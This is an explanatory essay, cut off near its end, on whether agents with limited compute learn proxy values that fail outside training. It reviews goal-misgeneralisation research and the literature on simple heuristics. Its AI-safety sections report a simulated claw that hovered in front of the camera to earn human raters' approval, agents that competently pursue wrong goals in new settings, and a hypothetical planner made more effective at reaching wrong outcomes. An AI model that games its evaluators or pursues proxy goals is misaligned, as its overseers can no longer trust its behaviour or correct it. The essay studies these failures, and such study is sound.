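# Do agents with limited compute learn proxy values that fail outside their training environment?

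## What heuristic values are and what the question asks

A heuristic is a decision rule that ignores part of the available information. A baseball outfielder who watches a high ball and runs so that the angle of gaze stays constant will reach the spot where it lands without estimating its speed, its spin or the wind. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives this as the simplest of several rules that players use. Agents with little memory, experience or time to think depend on such rules, and most research on them concerns how people and animals act or judge. A heuristic value is a similar shortcut in what an agent wants. It is a goal the agent has acquired because it is easier to learn or act on than the one its designers intended. Heuristic values matter to AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm, because a capable system with a slightly wrong goal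 can do more damage than a system that breaks.

### Training by reward

Many AI systems learn at least partly by reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The agent observes its situation and acts, a reward function returns a number for what happened, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make behavior that led to high numbers more likely. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) writes the reward function as R: S × A × S → ℝ, which assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. Repeating this process many times produces a policy, a mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. A neural network usually computes this mapping, and training changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists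 the typical training stages of today's leading systems: learning from raw data without labels, imitating chosen examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify success.

At each of these stages, the designers supply a reward and the algorithm keeps parameters that score well. Nobody writes a goal into the network by hand, and a network can score well for more than one reason. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) illustrates this with a lamp. Suppose pressing a button always turns the lamp on ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises lamplight will behave identically, so any score based on behaviour will be the same for both.

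Capacity means the resources that limit a learner: its parameters, its memory, the data it sees, how many steps ahead it can plan and how long it can compute before acting. These can vary independently. A huge network, for example, may have few examples to learn from. A network's size strictly limits how complex a function it can represent. Training improves performance as far as it can within that limit, which favours compact policies.

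How well a policy seems to have learned depends on the test data. The usual test uses held-out examples from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different source, in which some regularity of the training environment (the tasks, data and rewards that shaped the system) no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example in which a classifier learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the moons are smaller than the stars and the two shapes tend to appear in different places, so a classifier can use shape, the number of white pixels or location. Testing it on new pictures from the same source doesn't show which rule it uses. If the sizes were randomised, a classifier that counted pixels would make mistakes. A standard network used location, whereas people would use shape.

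*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every input in the training domain but has a shorter description. For example, if a training set for recognising balanced strings (strings whose brackets match up) contains only two of them, a memorised list of those two can be shorter than the general rule, but it rejects every longer balanced string.

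### A rule for getting food and a taste for sweetness

A hungry visitor to an unfamiliar town who heads for the busiest restaurant is using a heuristic for acting. The rule ignores the menu, the prices and the reviews, and it serves a separate aim, getting a decent meal. If the restaurant turns out to be bad, the visitor drops the rule but still wants a decent meal.

A taste for sweetness, by contrast, is a heuristic value. *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis*, a 2025 review, describes sweetness as a reliable sign of calories in ancestral environments, where food was uncertain and a liking for sweet things helped people survive. *Determinants of Sweetness Preference*, an earlier review of human studies, treats this origin only as a hypothesis. Either way, people like sweet food for its taste, not as a means to calories. A diet drink satisfies the want but supplies almost no energy, and people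 who know this still like it. A heuristic value differs from a heuristic for acting because the want persists even after a person learns that it no longer brings what it used to.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superintelligent AI, argues that evolution instilled a taste for sugar instead of a concern for nutrition because our ancestors had to eat before they could understand food. Genes could link the taste of sugar to an existing system of pleasure far more easily than they could encode a concept of nutrition. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* makes a more general argument that treats the choice of a proxy as computation done in advance. Evolution selected for people who directly wanted things that tend to help survival and reproduction, so each person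 did not have to infer what would help. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

The agent gets this saving only while the link between the proxy and the original target stays fairly stable. The same paper also points out a limit to the comparison with evolution. Evolution has to specify a brain through the limited information that DNA can carry, while training sets each parameter of a neural network directly, so the pressure towards short and simple wants may be weaker in machines.

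A proxy goal is anything a system pursues that correlated with the intended goal in training but differs from it. Heuristic values are the proxy goals that a system acquired because they took little memory or compute. Other proxy goals arise for unrelated reasons. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by looking for weights on cost, stops and night travel that explain her past bookings. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant finds +1, −5 and +2, which fit the same bookings equally well, and it books her the worst flight on the list, which is expensive and at night. Both sets of weights take three numbers to store and the same compute to apply. Because Alice's bookings fit both sets equally well, a bigger computer would not have shown which was right.

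### Three ways to go wrong

Sometimes the reward itself is wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw that was trained from human ratings to grasp a ball. It learned instead to hover between the camera and the ball, and the raters rewarded it because this looked like grasping.

In the two remaining failures, the reward is correct and the agent fails only in a new setting. Shah and colleagues show both with one agent, which moves through a three-dimensional world and must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. It earns a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one. During training, a partner that knows the order is often present, and the agent learns to follow it. When the experimenters turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the edge of the map and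 does nothing sensible, so it has lost its competence. When they swap the partner for one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoids obstacles skilfully, but it follows the new partner and collects repeated penalties. It has kept its competence but pursues a different goal, which is to follow the partner. Its score ended well below zero, even though it could observe its own past rewards. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

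Competent pursuit of a wrong goal in a new setting, after training with a correct reward, is goal misgeneralisation. The definition that Shah and colleagues give is behavioural and has two parts. A system is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a few more training examples, would get it to do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view that behaviour, without any tuning, as doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralisation then occurs when, in the test setting,

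- the system has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The condition about capabilities excludes systems that could not have done the right thing anyway. Langosco and colleagues' earlier definition did not include this condition. It required only that the agent get a low reward in the new setting and that a model of goal-pursuing agents explain its behaviour better than a model of arbitrary policies does. One example is their agent in the video game CoinRun, which ran past the coin it was meant to collect.

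Neither definition depends on whether anything inside the system represents a goal, so both can be applied to networks whose internals nobody can interpret. But the same behaviour can fit many goals, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. Behaviour also doesn't always show which failure has occurred. For example, they discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried that goal over to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward was at fault.

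### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians split the error of a predictor into parts, and both sides of the debate over limited learners use the split. In words,

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise.

In symbols, let f(x) be the true value at a point x, y a noisy observation of it, and f̂(x) the prediction of a model fitted to a random sample of data. Let E stand for the average over samples and observations, and σ² for the variance of the noise. Then

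E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − E[f̂(x)])²] + σ².

Bias is how far the average prediction is from the truth, variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next, and noise is the error that no model can remove.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the split between bias and variance by fitting curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More flexible curves matched their own samples better, but a fairly simple degree-4 polynomial best predicted the other days. In an artificial version, where the true pattern was a degree-3 polynomial, a degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 one. Only the degree-10 curve could match the true shape, but it also fitted the noise in each sample, which added more error through variance than it removed by reducing bias. Rules like take-the-best, which decides on a single cue, succeed because they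 too reduce variance by more than they increase bias.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) apply the decomposition to repeated answers from one trained model, rather than to a model refitted to many samples. They give the model the same task many times, usually at least 30. Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake each time, which they interpret as consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance is the scatter among the answers. A proxy goal should show up as bias on this measure, but bias does not imply a proxy goal. A model that always makes the same mistake in long division is also biased, and that mistake need not come from pursuing a wrong goal.

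Bias and variance also depend on where the examples come from. A rule that counts white pixels makes no errors on the original pictures of stars and moons, but the same rule has a large bias when the sizes of the shapes are randomised. No measurement on the original pictures would have revealed that bias.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether agents with limited compute learn proxy values that fail outside their training environment combines three claims, and each could be true without the others.

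The claim that limits push learners towards proxies is causal, so finding a proxy goal in a small system does not establish it. If a learner with ample capacity would pick up the same proxy from the same training, as Alice's flight assistant would, the limits did not cause it. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because they use simpler features or because the learner has more chances to achieve them. This makes it plausible that limits play a role, but it does not show how large that role is.

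An agent might follow its partner by reflex, with no preference among outcomes, so following a proxy doesn't show that the agent holds it as a goal. Ngo and colleagues reserve the term "internally represented goals" for policies that consistently choose what to do by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, a much stricter standard than the behavioural definition. Brown and Young offer evidence that falls between the two. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and trained some of them on a second object afterwards. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. The training didn't require consistent choices between two objects, but when the researchers gave every object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per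 cent of the pairs they had held back. The agents had something like a ranking, though a network that steers towards whatever looks most like its old target would produce one too. The result therefore supports coherent preferences but leaves open whether the agents plan.

Only some changes in the environment break the link between a proxy and reward, and an agent can cause such a change itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields gave protection but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had already experienced the grid without monsters and did not make this mistake.

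### Two ways of adding compute

Whether more compute would help depends on how the developer uses it. The developer can train a larger system from scratch, which then learns its goals anew. Or the developer can take a system whose goals are already fixed and give it more time to think, a deeper search, or a better model of the world.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* says large capacity may be "both a blessing and a curse" when a network is trained from scratch. A bigger network can represent a complicated intended goal more accurately, which removes one source of error. But it is also more likely to contain a process that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own, which may not be the intended one.

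The danger is plainer when an agent's goals are fixed. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. If the scoring is systematically off, better predictions make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcomes. This can happen even if the agent's environment stays the same. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes a hypothetical cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and which believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists, and then it stops. Similarly, food technology made sweetness far easier to get for people with a sweet tooth, but didn't change their taste for it.

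Much real development falls between these cases, because companies keep training models they already have. In Brown and Young's two-stage experiments, agents still valued features of their first target after training on a second target that lacked them. Further training can therefore change a system's goals without erasing the old ones, so comparing small and large models trained from scratch cannot settle what further training will do.

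## Why simple rules sometimes predict better than optimisation

People usually explain rules of thumb as a way to save effort. An agent short of time or memory settles for a slightly worse answer because the better one takes too much work. Gigerenzer and Brighton call this the accuracy–effort trade-off. On this account, an agent with unlimited resources would have no use for heuristics, and a long tradition holds that good reasoning uses all the available evidence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended this in 1947 for anyone estimating a probability, and the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that it is irrational to have an observation on record and not use it.

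The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer, Henry Brighton and Peter Todd deny that the trade-off between effort and accuracy is a general law. They hold that a simple rule can be more accurate than a method that uses more information and computation, even when the extra information and computation take no effort. They call such cases less-is-more effects. Their claim is that past some point more information or computation makes predictions worse, not that the least informed rule is best. That point depends on the environment, so they study ecological rationality, the question of which environments a given rule succeeds or fails in.

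If they are right, an agent could have a reason to rely on heuristics even if it had more computing power.

### Tallying and take-the-best

Most of the evidence concerns two rules for comparing a pair of objects, for example to decide which of two cities has more inhabitants. Both rules use cues, which here are yes/no facts such as whether a city is a state capital or has a football team in the top league.

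Tallying counts the cues in favour of each object and picks the object with more. It weights all cues equally, so its user needs to know only each cue's direction, meaning whether a yes suggests a larger or smaller city. The standard alternative is multiple linear regression, which finds the cue weights that make the weighted sum fit the known cases as closely as possible. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that equal weights predicted almost as well as regression, and sometimes better.

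Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced in 1996, uses a single cue for each decision. It has three steps:

1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two objects differ.
3. Choose the object that this cue favours.

The validity of a cue is the share of correct answers it gives by itself. For cue i,

vᵢ = Rᵢ / (Rᵢ + Wᵢ),

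where Rᵢ is the number of known pairs in which the cue points to the right object and Wᵢ is the number in which it points to the wrong one. Pairs that the cue cannot separate do not count. If having a top football team separates 50 pairs of cities and points to the larger city in 40 of them, its validity is 0.8.

Take-the-best ignores every cue that comes after the deciding one, even if they all point the other way. It also ignores overlap between cues, because it computes each cue's validity separately. If most state capitals have a top football team, for example, being a capital and having a team provide partly the same information, and regression adjusts its weights for this.

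The rule takes little computation to use, but learning the order of the cues can take more. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) cites two critics' calculation that ordering nine cues from data on 83 German cities takes 30,627 comparisons. Katsikopoulos and colleagues respond that a person can use an order that others have worked out, or learn a good enough one from a handful of cases.

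### The contest across 20 data sets

The early results on tallying had a flaw: researchers had tested regression on cases it had not seen, but had not done the same with tallying. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein put the methods on an equal footing. They used 20 data sets, ten of them from a textbook on regression, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate, which of two houses sells for more and which of two mammals sleeps longer. They split each data set in half, let each method learn from one half, tested it on the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, report the averages:

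| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (take-the-best with cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but lost nine points on new ones, while each simple rule lost four. Take-the-best predicted the new cases better than the other three methods, although it used less than a third of the cues. This surprised its inventors, who had expected its simplicity to make it slightly less accurate. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked audiences to predict the result, experienced decision theorists guessed that take-the-best would score five to ten points below regression, and nobody guessed that it would win.

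The researchers had made regression's task harder by turning every numerical cue into a yes/no cue, split at the median, so that a house was simply large or small. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also give results with the full numbers. Regression and take-the-best then both get 76 per cent of new cases right, so take-the-best no longer wins. The tie is still remarkable, because regression weighs every cue, while take-the-best with full numbers nearly always decides on its first. Even with yes/no cues, naive Bayes, which combines the cues' probabilities as if the cues were independent of each other, did better than take-the-best, scoring 73 per cent.

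### Neural networks and other rivals

Regression is a limited comparison because it can only add cues up. *Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) therefore compares take-the-best with four more flexible methods on the German cities problem. One was a neural network with nine inputs, two hidden units and one output. Two others judged new comparisons by their similarity to stored ones, and the last, C4.5, built a decision tree. The 83 cities give 6,806 comparisons when each pair appears in both orders, and each method trained on varying shares of them. Take-the-best matched or beat the others when trained on up to about 40 per cent of the data. With more data, the flexible methods did slightly better. Because all the scores were so close, Chater and colleagues concluded that the results gave no strong reason to prefer take-the-best as a model of how people think.

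However, their scoring favoured the flexible methods because they tested each method on all 6,806 comparisons, including those it had trained on. A method that trained on 80 per cent of the comparisons could score well by memorising them. Brighton reanalysed the contest in 2006 and counted only unseen cases. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that take-the-best then beat every rival at every size of training set, and that the pattern was similar in most of the 20 data sets. The rivals they plot are a single-layer network, a method that copies the most similar known case, two tree-building algorithms and a variant of take-the-best. They don't plot a network with a hidden layer, but they report that neural networks perform much like the other flexible methods on such tasks.

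*Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) extends the comparison to house prices, the number of species on Galapagos islands and the lifespans of mammals. Take-the-best again predicted more accurately than its competitors at most training sample sizes. Experienced retail managers also often use a simple rule, assuming that a customer who has bought nothing for nine months is inactive. This rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a sophisticated statistical model of purchasing.

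The largest of the 20 data sets held only 395 objects and the network had only two hidden units, which is tiny by present standards. The contests are good evidence about learning from very little data, but they don't show how a large network performs after training on billions of examples.

### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute these wins to lower variance. Nine cues form 36 pairs, and a method that adjusts for overlap between cues has to estimate the relation within each pair from the same few cities. Each estimate partly reflects chance features of the sample. Take-the-best makes none of these estimates, so its predictions vary less from sample to sample.

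The best evidence for this explanation comes from the "greedy" variant of take-the-best that Brighton included in his contest. It also decides on a single cue, but it uses more computation to order the cues. After choosing the first cue, it recalculates the validity of the others on the pairs that the first cue leaves undecided, and it repeats this step for each later cue. Other researchers have proved that the greedy version fits known cases better. On new cases in the city problem, however, its accuracy dropped to about the level of the neural, similarity-based and tree-building methods. The two versions differ only in how much computation goes into ordering the cues, so the extra computation must have caused the drop.

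Extra computation sometimes improves prediction. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments in which they knew the true pattern, so they could separate bias from variance. In the first, every cue was right whenever it separated a pair, but some cues separated more pairs than others. Ordinary take-the-best predicted better there than the more elaborate greedy version. In the second, the cues were uncorrelated and their importance fell off steeply, and the greedy version predicted better. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment, so the differences in accuracy came from variance alone. A rule can therefore match the true structure of its environment and still predict less accurately than a more elaborate one.

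Take-the-best can predict well after learning from very little data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues trained several methods on two to ten objects from each of 19 data sets. With seven objects, take-the-best with full numbers got 74 per cent of new cases right, close to the 76 per cent it reached after learning from half of all the objects. Regression with full numbers needed nine objects to overtake tallying. Such small samples usually gave take-the-best the wrong order of cues, but for its yes/no version, the correlation between getting the order right and predicting well never exceeded 0.2.

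The directions of the cues mattered far more than their order. With two training objects, the correlation between getting the directions right and predicting well was between 0.6 and 0.7. Directions are also easy to learn. Two objects were enough to get a cue's direction right about 60 per cent of the time, and ten were enough for 80 per cent. The order still matters somewhat, because the minimalist rule uses the same directions in a random order and predicts less well.

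### Strong prior beliefs instead of simple rules

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) accepts that heuristics often beat regression but argues that simplicity is never an advantage in itself. On this account, simple rules do well because they act like strong beliefs about the world that happen to be roughly true, and an agent could do better still by holding the same beliefs less rigidly.

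In Bayesian statistics a prior is what a learner believes before seeing the data. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to shift it. Parpart and colleagues start from ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights:

ŵ = argmin { ‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖² }, minimising over w.

Here y records which object won each training comparison, X records how the objects differed on each cue, w is the list of weights and θ is the size of the penalty. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the training data. When θ is zero, the method is ordinary regression. The penalty has the same effect as a prior belief that every weight is near zero, and the variance of that prior, η², shrinks as θ grows.

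Parpart and colleagues then assume that the learner knows the direction of every cue, and they gradually strengthen the prior. All the weights shrink towards zero, but they also become equal in size. As η → 0, the expected value of wᵢ/η approaches √(2/π) for every cue, with a plus or minus sign that matches the cue's direction. Only the ratios between the weights affect which of two objects the model chooses, so in the limit it counts cues, which is tallying. With a very weak prior, the same model is a regression whose weights have the correct signs.

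Their second model learns the direction of each cue from the data and applies the prior only to the overlap between cues. As this prior becomes infinitely strong, the model makes the same choices as take-the-best if it decides by its strongest output, and becomes tallying if it instead counts the outputs on each side.

They ran both models on the 20 data sets, with 10, 20 or 115 training comparisons (two were too small for 115). In the first model, an intermediate prior predicted best on every data set at every training size. Even the regression end of the range beat tallying, because the researchers had given the model the correct signs. This suggests that regression on small samples predicts worse than tallying largely because it gets signs wrong, which fits the finding of Katsikopoulos and colleagues about directions.

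The less-is-more effects returned in the second model, which had to learn the signs. With 10 or 20 training comparisons, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 of the 20 data sets and take-the-best beat it in 18. But intermediate priors again did better than either extreme, in all 20 data sets for the tallying version and usually for the take-the-best version.

This is a strong reply to the claim that throwing information away can be the best policy, but it is weaker as practical advice. Parpart and colleagues tried about twenty strengths and looked at which predicted best on the test cases, whereas a real learner would have to choose a strength without seeing the answers. That choice may not be very hard, because the best strength stayed roughly the same as the training set grew. Parpart and colleagues also set aside how much computation the models need, and they leave open whether a brain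 could run the intermediate ones. If it could not, heuristics would again be a compromise between accuracy and effort.

Gigerenzer and Brighton partly agree with Parpart and colleagues. Both groups attribute the success of simple rules to a shortage of data, and Gigerenzer and Brighton also cite ridge regression as a method that gains accuracy by accepting some bias. An agent with little data needs some bias however fast it can compute. According to Parpart and colleagues' results, extra computation lets it use a milder bias than a heuristic imposes.

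### When each rule wins

The clearest case in which simple rules predict better is when there are few observations. Parpart and colleagues reanalysed one of the data sets, which covers the prices of 22 houses, each described by ten cues. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training comparisons, but worse after 100. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a 1975 analysis that found tallying succeeded when there were no more than ten objects per cue.

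Low predictability also helps simple rules, because noise makes precise weights unreliable. In the 1975 analysis, the threshold for tallying was an R² of 0.5 or less, meaning that the best weighted sum of the cues explains at most half the variation in the outcome.

The same analysis found that tallying does well when cues are correlated. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2007) instead recommend tallying when cues overlap little, and take-the-best when they overlap moderately or strongly. The two statements probably compare tallying with different methods. Correlated cues help tallying relative to regression, which can't easily separate the contributions of cues that rise and fall together. This doesn't help tallying relative to take-the-best, because cues that mostly repeat the first one add little when counted.

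The importance of the cues matters too. Take-the-best suits an environment in which each cue outweighs all the lesser cues combined. If the weights in order are w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the condition is

wᵢ ≥ the sum of all wₖ with k > i, for every cue i.

When no combination of lesser cues can outweigh a more important one, and the order of validities matches the order of weights, take-the-best and a linear model with those weights make the same choices. Take-the-best loses nothing by stopping at the first cue that separates the pair, because the later cues could not change the choice. Where the cues are about equally useful, stopping early discards information, and tallying does better.

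A related result applies to cues that are independent of each other once the right answer is known. A cue with validity v has odds v/(1 − v) of being right. Take-the-best is optimal if each cue's odds exceed the product of the odds of all the cues ranked below it. For example, validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 give odds of 9, about 2.3 and 1.5, which meet the condition because 9 is more than 2.3 × 1.5 and 2.3 is more than 1.5.

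### Eight objects and 28 pairs

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose that three yes/no cues, A, B and C, add 4, 2 and 1 to an object's value when the answer is yes. There are eight possible objects, with values from 0 to 7, which form 28 pairs. For each cue, the two objects differ in 16 of those pairs. The object with a yes has the higher value in all 16 pairs for cue A, 12 for cue B and 10 for cue C. The cues' validities, meaning the share of these 16 pairs they get right, are therefore 1, 0.75 and 0.625.

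Take-the-best checks A, then B, then C, and gets all 28 pairs right, because A is worth more than B and C together (4 against 2 + 1) and B is worth more than C (2 against 1). Tallying finds a tie in six pairs and has to guess, so it gets three of them right on average. It gets 21 of the other 22 right, for an expected total of 24. In the remaining pair, it wrongly prefers the object with B and C, worth 3, to the object with only A, worth 4.

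Now suppose that the environment changes but the agent keeps the order and the directions it learned.

| Weights of A, B and C | Take-the-best, old order | Tallying (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 (as learned) | 28 | 24 |
| 4, 1, 2 (lesser cues swap) | 26 | 24 |
| 1, 2, 4 (order reverses) | 20 | 24 |
| −4, 2, 1 (main cue changes direction) | 12 | 14 |

When the weights reverse, take-the-best still relies on cue A whenever that cue distinguishes the options, although A is now the least valid cue. Tallying ignores the order of the cues, so it loses no accuracy. When the main cue changes direction, tallying does no better than guessing, and take-the-best does worse than guessing.

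Using all the cues would not have protected the agent. A regression that had learned the weights 4, 2 and 1 would make the same choices as take-the-best in all four environments, so its number of correct pairs would also fall from 28 to 20 when the weights reversed. The errors come from relying on an old ranking, and ignoring the lesser cues causes no more of them. If the agent re-estimated the validities after the reversal, it would put C first, and take-the-best would again get all 28 pairs right.

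### New cases and new environments

Most comparisons of simple rules with complex methods cannot detect failure outside the training environment, because they test on held-out cases from the same source as the training cases. Busemeyer and Wang's *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* (2000) contrasts this method, cross-validation, with a more demanding test on cases from a new design. In this literature, "robust" often means only success under cross-validation. Katsikopoulos and colleagues, for example, use it for good performance after training on very small sets.

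In the main simulations by Parpart and colleagues, an object from the training comparisons could reappear in a test comparison. When they tested the models only on new objects, every model lost a few points, and those with weaker priors lost more. This slightly favours heuristics, but the new objects came from the same population as the training objects, so the test was only a small step towards unfamiliar cases.

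Todd and Gigerenzer argued in 2000 that simple rules should also keep working through some changes in the environment, because important relationships tend to be more stable than minor ones. For example, April is reliably rainy in northern places, but the flowers in May depend on a combination of temperature, rain, seeds and insects that varies much more from year to year. A rule that uses only the main cues would be unaffected by most of the change. The example of the 28 pairs supports this, since take-the-best loses only two pairs when the two lesser cues swap weights. But the argument assumes that the main cue stays reliable, and a rule that depends on that cue has no way to compensate if it doesn't.

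The second study by Katsikopoulos and colleagues comes closer to testing such a mismatch. They asked 50 students in Berlin to guess the directions of 51 cues in ten of the data sets, mostly about things the students had little experience of, such as house prices in Erie, Pennsylvania. The students guessed 67 per cent correctly. The researchers then ran take-the-best and tallying with these guesses and compared the results with those of versions that had learned from half of the actual data.

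In seven of the data sets, each rule got 68 per cent of the pairs right with the majority's guesses, as good as or slightly better than the versions trained on data. In the other three, which concerned mammals' sleep, road accidents and fuel consumption, common sense was misleading. Many students expected lower speed limits to go with fewer accidents, for example, but in these data the stretches of road with lower limits had more. In these three data sets, take-the-best fell to 42 per cent with the guesses and tallying to 41 per cent, both worse than tossing a coin, while the versions trained on data scored 68 and 69 per cent.

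Pooling opinions did not help, because most students had made the same mistakes. Counting more cues did not help either. Katsikopoulos and colleagues compare tallying to a jury in which each cue has a vote. Adding jurors makes the majority more reliable if the new jurors are right more often than not, and less reliable if they are usually wrong.

The researchers chose the three difficult environments after seeing which directions people had got wrong, so a drop is unsurprising. Its size, however, shows that rules which do well on tiny samples can do worse than chance when their user brings assumptions from elsewhere. The researchers did not train any rule in one environment and then apply it in another, so the result is only indirect evidence about how a trained system behaves after its environment changes.

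Investment methods are fitted to past data and then used in a later period, when conditions may have changed. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of finding the best mix of investments, but he divided his own retirement savings equally among the options. A study that Gigerenzer and Brighton describe compared this equal split with 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems. Each optimising method estimated its parameters from ten years of data and was tested on the following month, then the ten-year window moved forward a month. The equal split came first on one measure of risk-adjusted returns, fifth on another, and second on how little trading it required. None of the optimising methods consistently earned more than the equal split.

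The equal split uses no past data, so it has no estimates to go out of date when the market changes. That may partly explain its success. But the optimising methods also had to estimate many quantities from ten years of noisy returns, and they could have lost for that reason even if the market had never changed. The published rankings do not separate the two effects.

A fixed rule can also produce very different results in a new place without any error in prediction. Todd and Gigerenzer report that 28 per cent of Americans and 99.9 per cent of French people become potential organ donors. They suggest that people in both countries mostly stick with the default, which is to be a donor in France and not to be one in most American states. Someone who moved from France to the United States and kept following this rule would probably change from donor to non-donor without changing their mind about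 donation.

People have some protection against using the wrong rule. Todd and Gigerenzer cite experiments in which participants switched between take-the-best and a weighted sum, depending on which predicted better in their environment. How people recognise which environment they are in is an open question. They also need feedback on whether the rule is serving its purpose, which they get when they predict city sizes or house prices and then learn the right answer. But an agent that wants the shortcut itself, as people want sweetness, counts getting it as success and so has no such reason to switch.

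## How learners with limited capacity arrive at heuristics

Psychologists wrote take-the-best and tallying by hand and then tested how well they predict. No one gives such rules to animals or neural networks, so something else must explain how they come to use them. One explanation is that a simple rule offers the best trade-off between performance and computation for an agent with limited compute.

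Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a sensible way of deciding must suit both the environment and the limits of the mind that uses it. His best-known example is satisficing, taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, illustrate it with a person who can choose among seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. If the second gamble always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, this person can take it without looking at the remaining five.

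### Benefit minus the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths turn Simon's idea into a formula. Of all the strategies an agent's brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest expected benefit after subtracting the expected cost of using it:

h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] }, maximising over the strategies h in H.

Here H is the set of strategies the brain can execute, and u(result) is the value of the decision a strategy leads to. The cost depends on the time t the strategy takes, the mental resources ρ it ties up, and λ, the value of those resources in other uses. Thinking has this cost because time and attention spent on one decision are not available for the next.

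The formula has no built-in preference for simple rules. Suppose a correct decision is worth 100 points and an agent has three strategies. Guessing takes no steps and is right half the time. Using one cue takes 2 steps and is right 70 per cent of the time, and weighing all the cues takes 20 steps and is right 80 per cent of the time. The expected points, after paying for the steps, depend on the price of a step:

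| Price per step | Guess | Use one cue | Weigh all cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 46 | −160 |
| 2 | 50 | 66 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69.8 | 78 |

The agent should guess when a step deducts more than 10 points, use one cue when it deducts between about 0.56 and 10, and weigh every cue when it deducts less. The environment and the accuracy of each strategy are the same in every row.

Gigerenzer and Todd object that, under theories of this kind, working out the best moment to stop thinking can take as much computation as solving the original problem. Lieder and Griffiths reply that the agent never has to solve the formula, because evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved it over many earlier decisions, and the agent uses the resulting rule. Since experience is limited too, they also give a looser version of the formula, which defines the best strategy relative to what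 the agent and its ancestors have learned about the environment.

They think it is too early to say how closely people fit the formula, and some evidence goes against it. For example, in experiments where people judge which way most of the dots on a screen are moving, they gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

### A network that pays for its complexity

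If learning solves the formula beforehand, a learner that faces many decisions and is penalized for complexity should develop heuristics on its own. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) tested this with a neural network in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*.

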